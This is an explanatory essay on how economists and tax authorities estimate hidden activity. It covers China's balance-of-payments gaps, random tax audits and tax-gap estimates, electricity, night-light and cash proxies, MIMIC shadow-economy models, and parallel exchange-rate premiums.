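China's current account surplus reached a record $735 billion in 2025, according to BOFIT's *China’s current account surplus hit an all-time high last year* (2026). Critics believe the true figure is higher. In 2022 SAFE changed how it calculates trade in goods for the balance of payments. Peters, in *China’s Customs-BOP Gap Is Not a Customs Problem*, a joint post for CFR, estimates that the change lowered the goods surplus by about $260 billion in 2023 and $184 billion in 2024. If the old method was right, China earned that much more than its accounts show, and a similar amount may have left unrecorded. *The Threat from China's Capital Flight* (Klein, 2023) puts outflows missing from the official financial accounts at perhaps $500 billion a year.

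SAFE's explanation is that some goods change owners without crossing the border, as when a foreign company has phones made in China and sells them there. The IMF's statisticians support the new method. But CFR's *China, Not Europe, is the Source of the World’s Imbalances* argues that the adjustment seems to vary to keep the errors close to zero. If so, the errors can no longer be used to detect leakage, because the compilers are offsetting them elsewhere in the accounts. The evidence is circumstantial, and an error of $42 billion in one quarter of 2025 suggests that any such smoothing is imperfect.

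*The Chinese Current Account Imbalances* (Ma and Wei, 2026) defends the official figures. It argues that tariff evasion and false claims for tax refunds inflate the customs surplus. Adjusting for both and for freight brings the two goods balances much closer.

Peters's post tests that explanation against the records of nine trading partners. Their figures differed from China's by about $74 billion in total in 2018. The difference had shrunk to between $10 billion and $17 billion by 2020 and stayed in that range while SAFE's adjustment grew. Exporters who began inflating their sales could have caused the narrowing, since the partners had previously recorded more trade than China. But fraud that began before 2020 can't easily explain an adjustment that grew afterwards. The test excludes Hong Kong and provides little evidence about the tariff evasion on imports that Ma and Wei also allow for.

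Some of the disagreement is again about what counts as "flight". Brookings' *China’s Achilles’ heel* calls the argument about an understated surplus a distraction and says that China's outflows fall far short of capital flight. A country with a large surplus has to acquire foreign assets, and Chinese state banks now buy many of the assets that the central bank used to buy for its reserves.

China also reports paying $125 billion more investment income to foreigners than it receives, despite having net foreign assets of about $4 trillion. CFR would expect a surplus of around $100 billion. Dooley's method infers hidden assets from missing income, but at a 3% return the $225 billion difference would imply $7.5 trillion of them, nearly twice China's recorded net foreign assets, so most of the difference probably has another cause. Ma and Wei suggest that some of China's foreign loans, including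 those connected with its Belt and Road infrastructure programme, may earn little or even lose money.

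## Tax evasion estimated from random audits

Tax authorities use random audits to estimate evasion such as a plumber hiding cash jobs from the tax office. International records contain little evidence of this kind of evasion because no money crosses a border. The audit results help estimate the tax gap, which is the difference between the tax legally due and the tax paid.

The results of ordinary audits can't be extrapolated to all taxpayers, because officials choose the returns that look suspicious. If a tax office audits 10,000 of its 1 million taxpayers and finds unpaid tax on 6,000 of the returns, it can't conclude that 60% of all taxpayers underpay. The true rate could be 5% if officials are good at identifying returns with unpaid tax, or 50% if they barely do better than chance.

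### Weights and sample sizes

With a random sample, the office knows the probability with which it selected each return. It divides the unpaid tax it finds on a return by that probability and adds up the results:

estimated unpaid tax = sum of (unpaid tax found on a return ÷ probability of selecting that return)

If a return has a 1/1,000 probability of being audited, it represents 1,000 returns in the estimate. The probabilities don't have to be equal, and tax authorities often sample high earners more heavily because a few of them can account for a lot of money. Suppose a country has 990,000 ordinary taxpayers and 10,000 rich ones. The tax authority audits 990 ordinary taxpayers, or one in 1,000, and finds a total of $200,000 in unpaid tax. It also audits 100 rich taxpayers, or one in 100, and finds a total of $500,000. The weighted estimate is $200,000 × 1,000 + $500,000 × 100 = $250 million.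 Scaling up the unweighted average of all 1,090 audits would give about $642 million, because rich taxpayers make up 9% of the sample but only 1% of the population.

The number of inspections needed depends on how rare evasion is. If evasion occurs in 1% of accounts and inspectors always recognise it, the chance of finding none in n random inspections is 0.99^n. For a 95% chance of finding at least one case:

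1 − 0.99^n ≥ 0.95, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

That means about 300 inspections. If evasion occurs in only 0.1% of accounts, the office needs about 3,000. If inspectors recognise only half the cases, it needs 600 instead of 300.

Finding one case is much easier than measuring the rate. If an office finds 3 cases in 300 inspections, the true rate probably lies between 0.2% and 2.9%. With 100 cases in 10,000 inspections, the range narrows to between 0.8% and 1.2%. Estimating the money involved can require even larger samples, because one very large case can change the total.

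### American random audits since 1963

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) began its first regular programme of random audits, the Taxpayer Compliance Measurement Program, in 1963. Auditors checked every line of each sampled return. According to GAO (1993), a report by Congress's audit office, IRS officials worried that the programme cost too much, burdened honest taxpayers and produced data too late to be useful. In 1994 the IRS nevertheless proposed a sample of about 150,000 taxpayers. Taxpayers, Congress and the media objected (GAO, 2002). The IRS's last detailed survey dated from the late 1980s, so it had to work with ageing data for more than a decade.

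The replacement, the National Research Program, began with about 47,000 returns for tax year 2001, according to GAO's *Tax Administration*. IRS staff first gather information about a taxpayer from the agency's files and from third parties, then decide whether they need an audit, so some taxpayers in the sample are never contacted.

Later samples were smaller. *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2025) pools the audits for tax years 2006 to 2013, which cover 105,167 taxpayers, or about 13,000 a year. Of these, 12,003 were in the top 1% by reported income, so someone in this group was about 13 times as likely as anyone else to be in the sample.

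### Correcting for what auditors miss

Auditors overlook some evasion even on returns they examine closely. In the audits for 2008–2013, they found that taxpayers left out 3.8% of their true income. Using the official method, Guyton and colleagues estimate the total at 10.7%. The other 6.9 percentage points, nearly two-thirds of that total, come from a statistical correction called detection-controlled estimation.

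The correction relies on differences between auditors. Suppose three auditors receive similar batches of returns and find an average of $1,000, $600 and $500 of unreported income per return. If the first auditor found everything, the true average is $1,000, and the three together found only 70% of the unreported income. The IRS uses a more elaborate model, but it also estimates what auditors would have found if all of them had been as good as the best.

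This correction is accurate only if supervisors assign cases without regard to suspected evasion. If they give the most suspicious returns to their best auditors, those auditors will seem better at finding evasion than they are, and the correction will be too large. The method also assumes that the best auditors find all evasion. Guyton and colleagues doubt this for hidden foreign accounts and complex businesses, where even a thorough auditor lacks the information needed to detect it. The correction is too small for that kind of evasion.

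The method is also much better at estimating a total than at dividing it among taxpayers. Auditors did not trace the extra income to particular returns, so economists have to make further assumptions to work out whether rich or poor taxpayers earned it.

### The latest official figures

The IRS's newest projection, for tax year 2022, is a gross tax gap of $696 billion, about 15% of the tax due. Of that, $539 billion was under-reported on filed returns, $94 billion was declared but not paid on time, and $63 billion was owed by people who didn't file a return on time. The IRS expected to collect about $90 billion of the total eventually, leaving a net gap of $606 billion.

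That estimate came out in October 2024, which looks quick by past standards. National Taxpayers Union's *Minding the Gap* (2024) lists the publication dates of most of the figures below.

| Tax years covered | Year published | Gross tax gap per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 2007 | $345 billion |
| 2006 | 2012 | $450 billion |
| 2008–2010 | 2016 | $458 billion |
| 2011–2013 | 2019 | $441 billion |
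| 2014–2016 | 2022 | $496 billion |
| 2021 (projection) | 2023 | $688 billion |
| 2022 (projection) | 2024 | $696 billion |

Each full estimate appeared six years after the last year it covered. Projections appear sooner because the IRS doesn't wait for new audits. Johnson explains in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that the IRS made its 2022 projection by adjusting audit results from 2014–2016 to reflect the returns people filed for that year. Such a projection can reflect economic growth or a shift towards self-employment, but it will largely miss any change in taxpayers' honesty since 2016.

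Small changes in the projected tax gap mean little. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *IRS Estimates a $606 Billion Tax Gap for 2022* reports a fall from $708 billion in 2021 to $696 billion in 2022. But the IRS had first estimated the 2021 gap at $688 billion, which would make the change an increase.

The IRS was due to publish a tax gap estimate for 2023 in autumn 2025. It had not done so by 17 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest*. Johnson, who set up an IRS research programme, warns that the delay will make it harder to judge how recent changes in tax law and staffing have affected compliance.

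HMRC, the British tax authority, is faster. Its *Tax gap 2024-25 estimated at 6.4%* (2026) appeared on 23 June 2026, less than 15 months after the end of the tax year. The gap was £59.2 billion, according to *Tax gap widens to 6.4% of total tax liabilities* (2026), a summary by ICAEW, an accountants' professional body. At the same time, HMRC raised its estimate for 2023–24 from 5.3% to 6% of tax due, or from £46.8 billion to £52.8 billion according to KPMG (2026). This £6 billion revision is almost as large as the gap's apparent growth of £6.4 billion in 2024–25. HMRC recommends the figures mainly as a guide to long-term trends.

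The tax gaps of the United Kingdom and the United States include more than deliberate evasion. In the United Kingdom, evasion makes up 12% of the gap, carelessness 35% and error 16%, according to PQ Magazine's *The UK tax gap is £59 billion*. For the United States, GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026) estimates that fraud costs the federal government between $116 billion and $304 billion a year, or roughly 2% to 6% of the tax due. Random audits contribute to both kinds of total, but an auditor who finds a missing payment often can't tell whether the taxpayer meant to hide it.

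### The Danish experiment

Random audits can also show which kinds of income people hide. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, analysed an experiment on a stratified sample of over 40,000 individual taxpayers in Denmark. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the other half. The next year, it sent randomly chosen people in both halves letters threatening an audit. Comparing the groups showed how an audit, or the threat of one, changed what people reported afterwards.

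Evasion depended heavily on whether a third party, such as an employer, had reported the income. An earlier version of the paper, *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, puts the evasion rate at 0.3% for income that third parties reported and 37% for other income. Third parties reported 95% of all income, so the overall rate was about 2% (0.95 × 0.3% + 0.05 × 37%).

According to *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, an NBER summary of the work, Kleven and colleagues attribute the 2% to third-party reporting, which makes cheating difficult, rather than to unusual honesty among Danes. A third-party report gives the tax authority a second record of the same payment, as a partner country's customs records do for trade. American figures show a similar contrast. Johnson reports that taxpayers declare wages with 99% accuracy but misreport about 55% of income for which the IRS has little or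 no outside information.

In the follow-up, Kleven and colleagues found that people reported substantially more of their income after an audit, and that the letters worked better when they stated a higher probability of an audit. This supports the explanation, because people who were simply honest would have had no additional income to report.

The low overall rate covers only evasion that Danish auditors could detect. At that time, the Danish authorities received no routine reports on secret Swiss accounts, and an auditor going through a taxpayer's papers was unlikely to find one.

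### Evasion that random audits missed

In random audits of American taxpayers, auditors found that people at most income levels had failed to report about 4% to 5% of their true income, but the top 0.01% had failed to report just 0.6%. Guyton and colleagues (2021) argued in the first version of their paper that the audits had missed much of the evasion at the top.

Some of the evidence comes from ordinary audits, which can't be extrapolated to the whole group but do set a minimum for how much it evaded. Between 2007 and 2013 the IRS audited about 17% of the top 0.01% each year and recommended an average of $967 million a year in extra tax, or 1.2% of what the entire group owed. The random audits, which are supposed to represent everyone in the group, implied that it had evaded less than 0.05%. The $967 million doesn't account for appeals, but they would have had to cancel more than 95% of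 it to bring the two estimates into line.

Some taxpayers in the random samples later disclosed hidden foreign accounts. IRS auditors had earlier checked whether 98 of them were complying with the rules on reporting such accounts, and had flagged fewer than five. This comparison slightly understates how often auditors detected hidden accounts, because anyone they had already caught would have had nothing left to disclose. But across the full random samples, auditors also found far fewer undeclared accounts than later disclosures would imply.

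Private businesses were the larger problem. Partnerships and S corporations generally pay no corporate income tax, and their owners pay tax on the profits instead. In the random audits of individuals, auditors rarely examined the businesses' own returns and found that owners had left out only 4.6% of this income. But in a separate random audit of 4,515 S corporations for 2003 and 2004, auditors found that the companies had left out 19.5% of their net income. The IRS has not run a random audit programme for partnerships since 1982. Missing this unreported income matters most at the top of the income distribution, where up to 45% of reported income comes through such businesses.

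Guyton and colleagues estimate the missing income under three sets of assumptions. The table leaves out detection-controlled estimation.

| | Random audits only | Low | Benchmark | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden offshore income added, 2007 | None | $29 billion | $60 billion | $165 billion |
| Assumed under-reporting of partnership and S corporation profits | None added | 19.5% | 20% | 26% |
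| Top 1%'s share of all unreported income | 11.4% | 20.7% | 33.0% | 44.2% |
| Top 0.01%'s share | 0.6% | 2.1% | 7.5% | 14.5% |

The additions raise total unreported income by only 11% to 29%, but they greatly change who appears to be hiding it. Even the low estimate nearly doubles the top 1%'s share. That estimate is closest to the audit evidence because it divides the missing business income among owners as the S corporation audits did. The benchmark assumes that owners at every income level hide the same fraction of their business profits. This is plausible, but no random audit has confirmed it.

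A bigger sample would not have solved this problem, because the auditors were not equipped to find these forms of evasion. Guyton and colleagues suggest that the rich have more reason to use them. Setting up a shell company costs about the same whether it hides $10,000 or $10 million, so it is worthwhile only at high incomes. High earners also face more audits, which makes it more valuable to hide money where a routine audit won't uncover it. Guyton and colleagues stress that they are criticizing the procedures of 2006–2013, not random audits in general. Foreign banks began reporting on their American customers in 2014, which has given auditors more information.

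### Leaked bank records and amnesties

Economists have used records from outside the audit system to study accounts that auditors can't find. In 2007 an employee of HSBC Switzerland copied the bank's internal files and gave them to the French government. The files covered more than 30,000 clients at a bank that managed about $120 billion, or 5% of all foreign wealth in Swiss banks, according to Microeconomic Insights' *Tax evasion and inequality*.

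In *Tax Evasion and Inequality*, Alstadsæter, Johannesen and Zucman (2019) matched the leaked files to income and wealth records for the populations of Denmark, Norway and Sweden. They did the same with data from Norwegian and Swedish tax amnesties, in which people had declared hidden wealth in return for lighter treatment. According to the EU Tax Observatory's summary, the richest 0.01% of households owned about half the wealth in the leaked files and the amnesty data. The researchers then applied this distribution to an estimate of Scandinavians' total offshore wealth and concluded that the richest 0.01% evaded about 25% of their taxes, whereas random audits had detected less than 5% at every level of wealth.

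Leaked records avoid the main fault of ordinary audits, because tax officials didn't choose whose records to take. The HSBC leak is still not a random sample of account holders, since the bank's clients may have differed from those of other banks. People who enter an amnesty select themselves, perhaps because they fear discovery more than others. These two biases have different causes, so the similar concentration of wealth in both sources is fairly good evidence that the very rich own much of the hidden wealth.

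The 25% figure is less certain because it also depends on the estimate of total offshore wealth. If Scandinavians held a third less wealth offshore than the team assumed, they would have evaded about a third less tax on it.

Newer American data also point to heavy concentration. Guyton and colleagues cite a study of foreign banks' reports for 2015–2018, which found that the top 0.01% by income owned about 33% of the wealth that American individuals and partnerships held in tax havens. Guyton and colleagues had assumed 36% in their own benchmark.

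### The dispute over top incomes

The distribution of evasion also matters for measuring inequality. Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman estimate that the top 1%'s share of American after-tax income rose from 9% in 1960 to 15% in 2019. Gerald Auten and David Splinter estimate that it rose only from 8% to 9%, according to *Measuring Income Inequality* by Gale, Sabelhaus and Thorpe. Both teams start with tax returns and add the income missing from them, so each needs a rule for deciding who earned it.

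Piketty and his co-authors assume that unreported business income broadly follows reported business income. They first use it to cancel any losses that owners reported, then divide the rest in proportion to reported profits. Auten and Splinter rely on random audits, with further assumptions about what the auditors missed. Marginal Revolution's *David Splinter responds to Saez and Zucman* (2020) reproduces a reply in which Splinter called this the most consequential difference between the two studies and argued that his own approach agreed with special audit studies. Marginal Revolution's *The Piketty-Saez-Zucman response to Auten and Splinter* (2023) quotes Auten and Splinter defending their method again in December 2023 as "fundamentally a data-driven approach". They added that other assumptions would change the top 1%'s share little.

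Agreement with audit data is weak evidence for an estimate if the audits missed offshore accounts and most business-level evasion. Auten and Splinter's method assigns about 18% of unreported income to the top 1% in every year. Guyton and colleagues, using detection-controlled estimation as well, get between 21.9% and 39.4% for the period they study. Reck, Risch and Zucman responded to Auten and Splinter's criticism of the 2021 version of that study by maintaining that random audits substantially understate evasion at the top. Zucman belongs to both the evasion team and the inequality team, so the two are not independent critics, but the comparison with ordinary audits doesn't depend on either team's view of inequality.

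Evasion nevertheless explains much less of the inequality dispute than the earlier exchanges suggested. In *Income Inequality in the United States*, Piketty, Saez and Zucman (2026) calculate that the top 1% receives 28.3% of underreported income in 2019 under their method and 11.4% under Auten and Splinter's. These percentages measure how much the top group's total income grows when the missing income is added, so they are not comparable with the 18% above. Auten and Splinter's treatment of evasion lowers the top 1%'s share of pretax income by 0.8 percentage points in 2019, but it also lowers the 1979 share by 0.6 points, so it accounts for only 5% of the difference between the two teams' trends since 1979. The treatment of legally tax-exempt business income accounts for 41%. An earlier version of Auten and Splinter's work counted this income as evasion, which made evasion seem more important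 to the dispute than it was.

It remains unclear whether the rich account for a larger share of tax evasion than they did in 1979. Partnerships and S corporations supplied 11% of the top 1%'s income in the 1980s and now supply about 36%, which makes an increase plausible. But Guyton and colleagues say they lack the data to measure how evasion through these businesses has changed.

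## Electricity, night lights and cash as proxies for unrecorded output

Economists often turn to proxies where a government has neither a good register of taxpayers nor enough trained staff to carry out random audits. A workshop that keeps no books still uses electricity, lights its rooms in the evening and probably takes cash.

### Electricity after the Soviet collapse

Official output in most former Soviet republics collapsed after 1989, but electricity use fell much less. Kaufmann and Kaliberda (1996) argued in *Integrating the Unofficial Economy into the Dynamics of Post-Socialist Economies* that production hidden from the authorities accounted for the difference, and estimated its size in 16 countries.

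Their method treats electricity use as a measure of all output and subtracts the official part:

change in total output = change in electricity use ÷ elasticity

unofficial output = total output − official output

The elasticity is the percentage by which electricity use changes when total output changes by 1%. The calculation also needs a starting share for unofficial output from another source. Kaufmann and Kaliberda used 12% as the 1989 share for the former Soviet republics, because earlier studies of the Soviet "second economy" had suggested roughly 10% to 15%.

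Suppose total output starts at 100, of which 12 is unofficial. Official output then falls by 30%, from 88 to 61.6, while electricity use falls by 10%. With an elasticity of 1, total output has fallen to 90, so unofficial output is 90 − 61.6 = 28.4, or about 32% of the total. The table repeats the calculation with other elasticities.

| Elasticity | Total output | Unofficial output | Unofficial share |
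|---|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | 91.3 | 29.7 | 33% |
| 1 | 90.0 | 28.4 | 32% |
| 0.9 | 88.9 | 27.3 | 31% |
| 0.5 | 80.0 | 18.4 | 23% |
| 0.35 | 71.4 | 9.8 | 14% |

Kaufmann and Kaliberda tested only elasticities close to 1. In one alternative scenario, they assumed elasticities during upswings of 0.9 in central and eastern Europe, 1 in the Baltic states and 1.15 in the other former Soviet republics. Ukraine's unofficial share in 1994 was 45.7% in this scenario, compared with 48.5% with an elasticity of 1. But *Energy Consumption as an Indicator of Hidden Economy* (Novkovska and Dumičić, 2018) uses much lower elasticities, about 0.35 for Macedonia and 0.48 for Croatia. With an elasticity of 0.35, unofficial output in the example shrinks, and its share of the total barely rises.

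Surveys partly support the Ukrainian estimate. Between 1993 and 1995, firms outside the state sector described 47% to 59% of their activity as unofficial, but a limited sample of state enterprises suggested a lower figure of about a third. Kaufmann and Kaliberda advise readers to treat their results as orders of magnitude.

### Starting shares, steel mills and winters

Varying Ukraine's starting share between 8% and 16% changes the 1994 result by only two or three percentage points either way, because official output had fallen so far. Elsewhere the starting share matters more, and economists disagree widely about it. Feige and Urban, in *Estimating the Size and Growth of Unrecorded Economic Activity in Transition Countries*, list estimates from 5% to 33% for Kazakhstan in 1989. In the worked example, with an elasticity of 1, those starting shares would give final shares of 26% and 48%.

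Feige and Urban extended the electricity estimates to 2001 and found that in ten countries, including Poland and Estonia, the unofficial share became negative in some years. This can happen whenever official output grows faster than electricity use for long enough. Suppose total output starts at 100, of which 88 is official. If official output rises by 30%, it reaches 114.4. If electricity use rises by only 10%, estimated total output is 110, which leaves −4.4 for the unofficial economy. Assuming a higher starting share for the unofficial economy removed most of the negative results in the former Soviet republics but not those in central Europe.

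The subtraction also depends on what official GDP already includes. Feige and Urban (2007), in *Measuring Underground (Unobserved, Non-Observed, Unrecorded) Economies in Transition Countries*, point out that statistical offices had begun adding allowances for hidden output. Romania's allowance rose from 6.7% of GDP in 1992 to 23.3% in 1998. If statisticians don't also revise earlier years, a larger allowance makes official output appear to grow, and the electricity method then shows the unofficial economy shrinking even though no firm has changed its behaviour.

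Electricity use can also change for reasons unrelated to total output. Kaufmann and Kaliberda knew this but expected the main distortions to roughly offset one another. Hanousek and Palda (2004), in *Mission Implausible III*, reply that the distortions change direction from year to year. Czech iron and steel production fell from 21 million tons in 1990 to 6 million in 1997, which cut electricity use far more than closing a service business of the same value would have. Many Czech households replaced coal stoves with gas or electric heating and bought more appliances, while factories began producing more with less power. *Electricity Intensity and Hidden Economy in Post-Socialist Countries*, which analyses 18 economies, finds that changes in industrial structure explain more of the differences in electricity use per unit of output than hidden production does. Computing use would be a similarly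 weak proxy for the activity of AI agents, since it too can change for unrelated reasons.

The Hungarian economist Mária Lackó tried to avoid the problem of industrial mix by using only household electricity, and applied the method to 20 countries in *Hidden Economy* (2000). Her first equation explains household electricity use by household spending, the price of electricity, the number of months that need heating, the availability of other fuels, and hidden output. Since hidden output can't be observed, a second equation explains it by taxes, welfare spending and the number of dependants per earner. Substituting the second equation into the first leaves only observable quantities. Lackó then treats the electricity use that taxes, welfare spending and dependants explain as the result of hidden output.

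The closure of a steel mill no longer distorts the estimate directly, but a household's purchase of an electric heater still can. The method also assumes that hidden work at home rises and falls with hidden work elsewhere. Using the results as evidence that high taxes cause hidden work would be circular, because taxes are an input to the estimate.

The two electricity methods often disagree. For Poland in 1994, total electricity use implied an unofficial economy of 15% of GDP and household use implied 33%, according to Hanousek and Palda. In Slovakia, the estimate based on total use fell from 17.6% to 14.6% between 1992 and 1994, while the estimate based on household use rose from 14.7% to 22.3%.

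Hanousek and Palda tested whether the weather could explain published electricity-based estimates for Czechia, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia. When a winter was one degree colder than the previous one, the estimated unofficial share of the economy rose by about 1.5 percentage points. They had only 26 observations, but the explanation is plausible because people use more electricity for heating in cold weather.

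Feige and Urban conclude that electricity use gives unreliable estimates of the unofficial economy's size but usable estimates of its growth, whereas Hanousek and Palda reject the growth estimates too. Weather could easily explain a change of two points in a year, so larger changes deserve more weight. Ukraine's official output fell by 56% in five years while its electricity use fell by about 25%. Without hidden production, each unit of output would have needed about 70% more electricity than before. Idle factories that still used power could account for some of that increase, but probably not all of it. The evidence that Ukraine's unofficial economy grew is therefore much better than the evidence that it reached 48.5% of the total.

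Electricity figures also appear quickly. In January 2026, Aris took the 2025 fall in Russian electricity use, the first since the pandemic, as a sign that the economy was slowing (*Russia's falling power demand highlights growing stagnation*). Under Kaufmann and Kaliberda's method, a fall in electricity use alongside rising official output would suggest that the unofficial economy was shrinking. Electricity data alone can't show which reading is right, or whether industry has become more efficient.

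### Light recorded from orbit

Satellites can record activity in places with no useful electricity statistics. The first such data economists used came from US Air Force weather satellites, whose sensors were designed to detect clouds by moonlight. *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space* (Henderson, Storeygard and Weil, 2012) describes how government scientists turned the images into a measure of artificial light.

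Each satellite passed over every place on Earth once a night, between 8.30 and 10 pm local time. Scientists discarded nights affected by a bright moon, late sunsets in summer, auroras, forest fires or cloud. They averaged the remaining nights, about 39 a year for a typical location, and gave each grid cell a brightness from 0 to 63. A cell covers about 0.86 square kilometres at the equator.

The sensors could not register further growth in a city centre that had reached the maximum reading of 63. Their sensitivity setting varied over time, and nobody recorded it. Sensors also differed between satellites and changed as they aged, so the same street could appear brighter one year without a new lamp. Henderson and colleagues deal with changes that affect readings worldwide by comparing countries within the same year.

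Rural output is especially hard to see in night lights. Even in the United States, 69% of the cells showed no light, and a larger harvest may not make a farm any brighter at night. The annual averages also can't show which month a slump happened in. Henderson and colleagues find that lights follow short-term swings in national growth as well as long-term growth, but a power cut could reduce a region's light much more than its output.

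Despite these faults, lights can improve on official data that are worse. When the compilers of the Penn World Tables, a widely used set of international GDP figures, revised them in 2006, only five of the ten slowest-growing African economies in the previous version remained among the bottom ten. Henderson and colleagues therefore combine the two sources:

estimated growth = w × official growth + (1 − w) × growth predicted from lights

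One estimate of a country's true economic growth is a weighted average of its officially reported growth and the growth predicted from changes in its night lights, with weights chosen to make the expected error as small as possible. The better a country's official statistics are, the closer the weight on reported growth is to 1. For countries with the weakest statistics, the two weights are roughly equal. The prediction comes from a comparison across countries, in which 1% more light goes with about 0.3% more measured GDP. Suppose a country reports growth of 4% and its lights brighten by 20%. Ignoring worldwide changes in the sensors, the predicted growth is 6%, and equal weights give an estimate of 5%.

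Henderson and colleagues estimate that when true GDP grows by 1%, light grows by slightly more than 1%. The figure of 0.3 is lower because light also changes for many other reasons, so the best prediction of GDP discounts most of any change in light.

Combining official growth figures with night lights works best if the errors in the two sources are unrelated, which is plausible because a mistake in a household survey doesn't affect what a satellite records. The exact weights are less certain. Chen and Nordhaus, in work that Henderson and colleagues cite, put a lower weight on lights. The revised growth rates differ from the official ones by up to three percentage points a year, but this difference isn't an estimate of hidden output because it also includes ordinary statistical errors and any deliberate exaggeration.

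Lights are more useful where there are no official figures to combine them with. Almost no country publishes GDP for individual cities, and few poor countries publish it for regions. Henderson and colleagues used lights to show that coastal areas of sub-Saharan Africa had grown more slowly than the interior, a comparison that national accounts could not provide.

### Growth that dictators report

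Night lights can also help detect when governments overstate output. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) compares lights with reported GDP in democracies and autocracies. The same increase in light went with a larger increase in reported GDP in autocracies, and Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%. An autocracy with true growth of 2% would report about 2.7%.

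The gap could arise because autocracies have more industries that produce a lot of output with little light, but such a difference would not easily produce the full pattern Martinez finds. The gap persists after Martinez controls for several country characteristics, and it is wider where governments have more reason to exaggerate or face fewer constraints. In an interview with the Harris School of Public Policy, Martinez adds that the inflated figures are concentrated in public investment and government consumption. Autocracies do not seem to inflate their trade figures, which other countries can check.

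*Reconsidering Regime Type and Growth*, a separate study, also uses night lights to argue that authoritarian governments overstate growth. Both studies could therefore share the proxy's faults. The Becker Friedman Institute's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Growth Estimates?*, a summary of Martinez's work, describes lights as largely immune to manipulation. That may remain true only while governments gain little from changing them. For example, a government could install more street lamps if lenders began to judge growth by satellite.

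### Cash

The American economist Phillip Cagan linked the demand for banknotes to tax evasion in 1958. Peter Gutmann turned the idea into a simple estimate of the hidden economy in 1977, which Hanousek and Palda set out. It assumes that hidden businesses use only cash, while legal ones keep a fixed ratio, k, of cash to bank deposits. With C for all the cash in the economy and D for all the deposits that people can withdraw on demand:

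hidden output = official output × (C − kD) ÷ (kD + D)

Here kD is the cash the official economy needs, and any cash beyond that belongs to the hidden economy. The formula also assumes that a unit of money supports the same output in both economies. To find k, the economist picks an early year and assumes there was no hidden economy then.

In the Czech Republic, cash rose from 29.2% of demand deposits in 1993 to 54.7% in 1999. Assuming there was no hidden economy in 1993, its size in 1999 would be (0.547 − 0.292) ÷ 1.292, or about 20% of official output. But hidden businesses already existed in 1993, and several banks later failed, which led savers to withdraw their deposits. If the legal economy's cash-to-deposit ratio had risen to 45%, the 1999 estimate would fall to about 7%.

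Vito Tanzi's method, which dates from the early 1980s, attributes to hidden work only the part of the extra cash that taxes explain. The economist estimates how the demand for cash depends on taxes and on ordinary influences, then multiplies the cash explained by taxes by the velocity of money, the number of times a unit of money changes hands in a year. If taxes explain $10 billion of cash and the economist assumes a velocity of 5, the estimate of hidden output is $50 billion, but if hidden traders store their banknotes and the true velocity is 2, hidden output is only $20 billion.

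*Household Tax Compliance and the Shadow Economy in Central and Southeastern Europe* lists dependence on a base year or base country among the weaknesses of this method and several similar ones. Domestic cash figures also leave out foreign currency, which Feige and Urban note that people in former communist countries often used for unrecorded business.

### The models behind shadow economy percentages

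Many of the percentages that newspapers quote for a country's "shadow economy" come from Friedrich Schneider and co-authors such as Leandro Medina, who have published figures for well over a hundred countries. They use a latent-variable model, usually a type called MIMIC, for "multiple indicators, multiple causes". It treats the hidden economy as a quantity that nobody observes but that has observable causes and effects. A simple version has three equations:

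hidden economy = a₁ × taxes + a₂ × unemployment + error

cash in use = b₁ × hidden economy + error

official growth = b₂ × hidden economy + error

A computer finds the coefficients that best reproduce how the observed quantities vary together. The resulting index has no natural unit. Doubling its causes' coefficients and its error would double the index, and halving both b's, the coefficients that multiply the index, would then keep the fit the same. To convert the index into a percentage of GDP, the economist needs an outside estimate for at least one year and a rule for applying it.

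Suppose the index rises from 50 to 60 and an outside estimate puts the hidden economy at 15% of GDP in the first year. Multiplying the index by 0.3 and subtracting 35 from it both match that estimate, but they give 18% and 25% for the second year. If the outside estimate is 30% instead, the multiplier becomes 0.6 and the second-year figure is 36%. The tax, unemployment and cash data are the same in all three cases.

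*Estimating the Underground Economy using MIMIC Models*, by the econometrician Trevor Breusch, examined three applications of MIMIC modelling and called the method "subjective and pliable in practice". Feige and Urban quote Breusch's objection that economists slide and scale their results in the name of benchmarking, often without documenting how. Breusch also found that undeclared transformations made the results depend on the units of the data. Neither Breusch nor Feige and Urban could obtain the details they needed to reproduce some of Schneider's figures.

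Dell'Anno and Schneider, who wrote one of the three applications, defend the model in *Estimating the underground economy by using MIMIC models*. In a later reply to Feige, *Comment on Feige's Paper*, Schneider maintains that the data are properly documented, discusses how to calibrate the index, and argues that Feige's own estimates are open to the same criticism. Good documentation would let others repeat the calculation, but it would not supply the index's missing unit. Other methods also rely on outside benchmarks, but that doesn't make this one more reliable.

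The benchmarks can also create false agreement between methods. Novkovska and Dumičić found that the standard electricity method gave estimates of Macedonia's hidden economy that swung between 30% and 60% within a few years. They added a parameter for the hidden economy's efficiency and chose its value so that their estimates would match Schneider's in 2001 and 2005. The match is therefore not evidence that either set of estimates has the right level.

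*Implausible Large Differences in the Sizes of Underground Economies* later proposed correcting the model for double counting, and Asllani used a version that removes permanent differences between countries. That version may better explain why informal work grows or shrinks, but it can't show how large the informal economy was to begin with. *Estimating the Size of the Shadow Economy* (2016) accepts that no ideal method exists.

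*Measuring the unobservable* recommends using statistical offices' own estimates of the size of the informal economy, because these offices can run special surveys and use confidential records that academics rarely see. Even those estimates need checking. A United Nations survey put the allowance for hidden output in Kyrgyzstan's GDP at 48% for 2000, while Feige and Urban found 13.1% for the same year.

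## Parallel exchange rates as a gauge of pressure on currency controls

Importers, travellers and savers who can't get dollars from a bank often buy them on the street, and the parallel premium measures how much more they pay there. Reinhart and Rogoff (2004), in *The Modern History of Exchange Rate Arrangements*, calculate it as:

premium = 100 × (parallel rate − official rate) ÷ official rate

Both rates are in local currency per dollar.

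### Ethiopia's 27%

In late July 2025 a dollar cost about 174 birr in Ethiopia's parallel market and 137 birr at the state-owned Commercial Bank of Ethiopia. The premium was (174 − 137) ÷ 137, or 27%.

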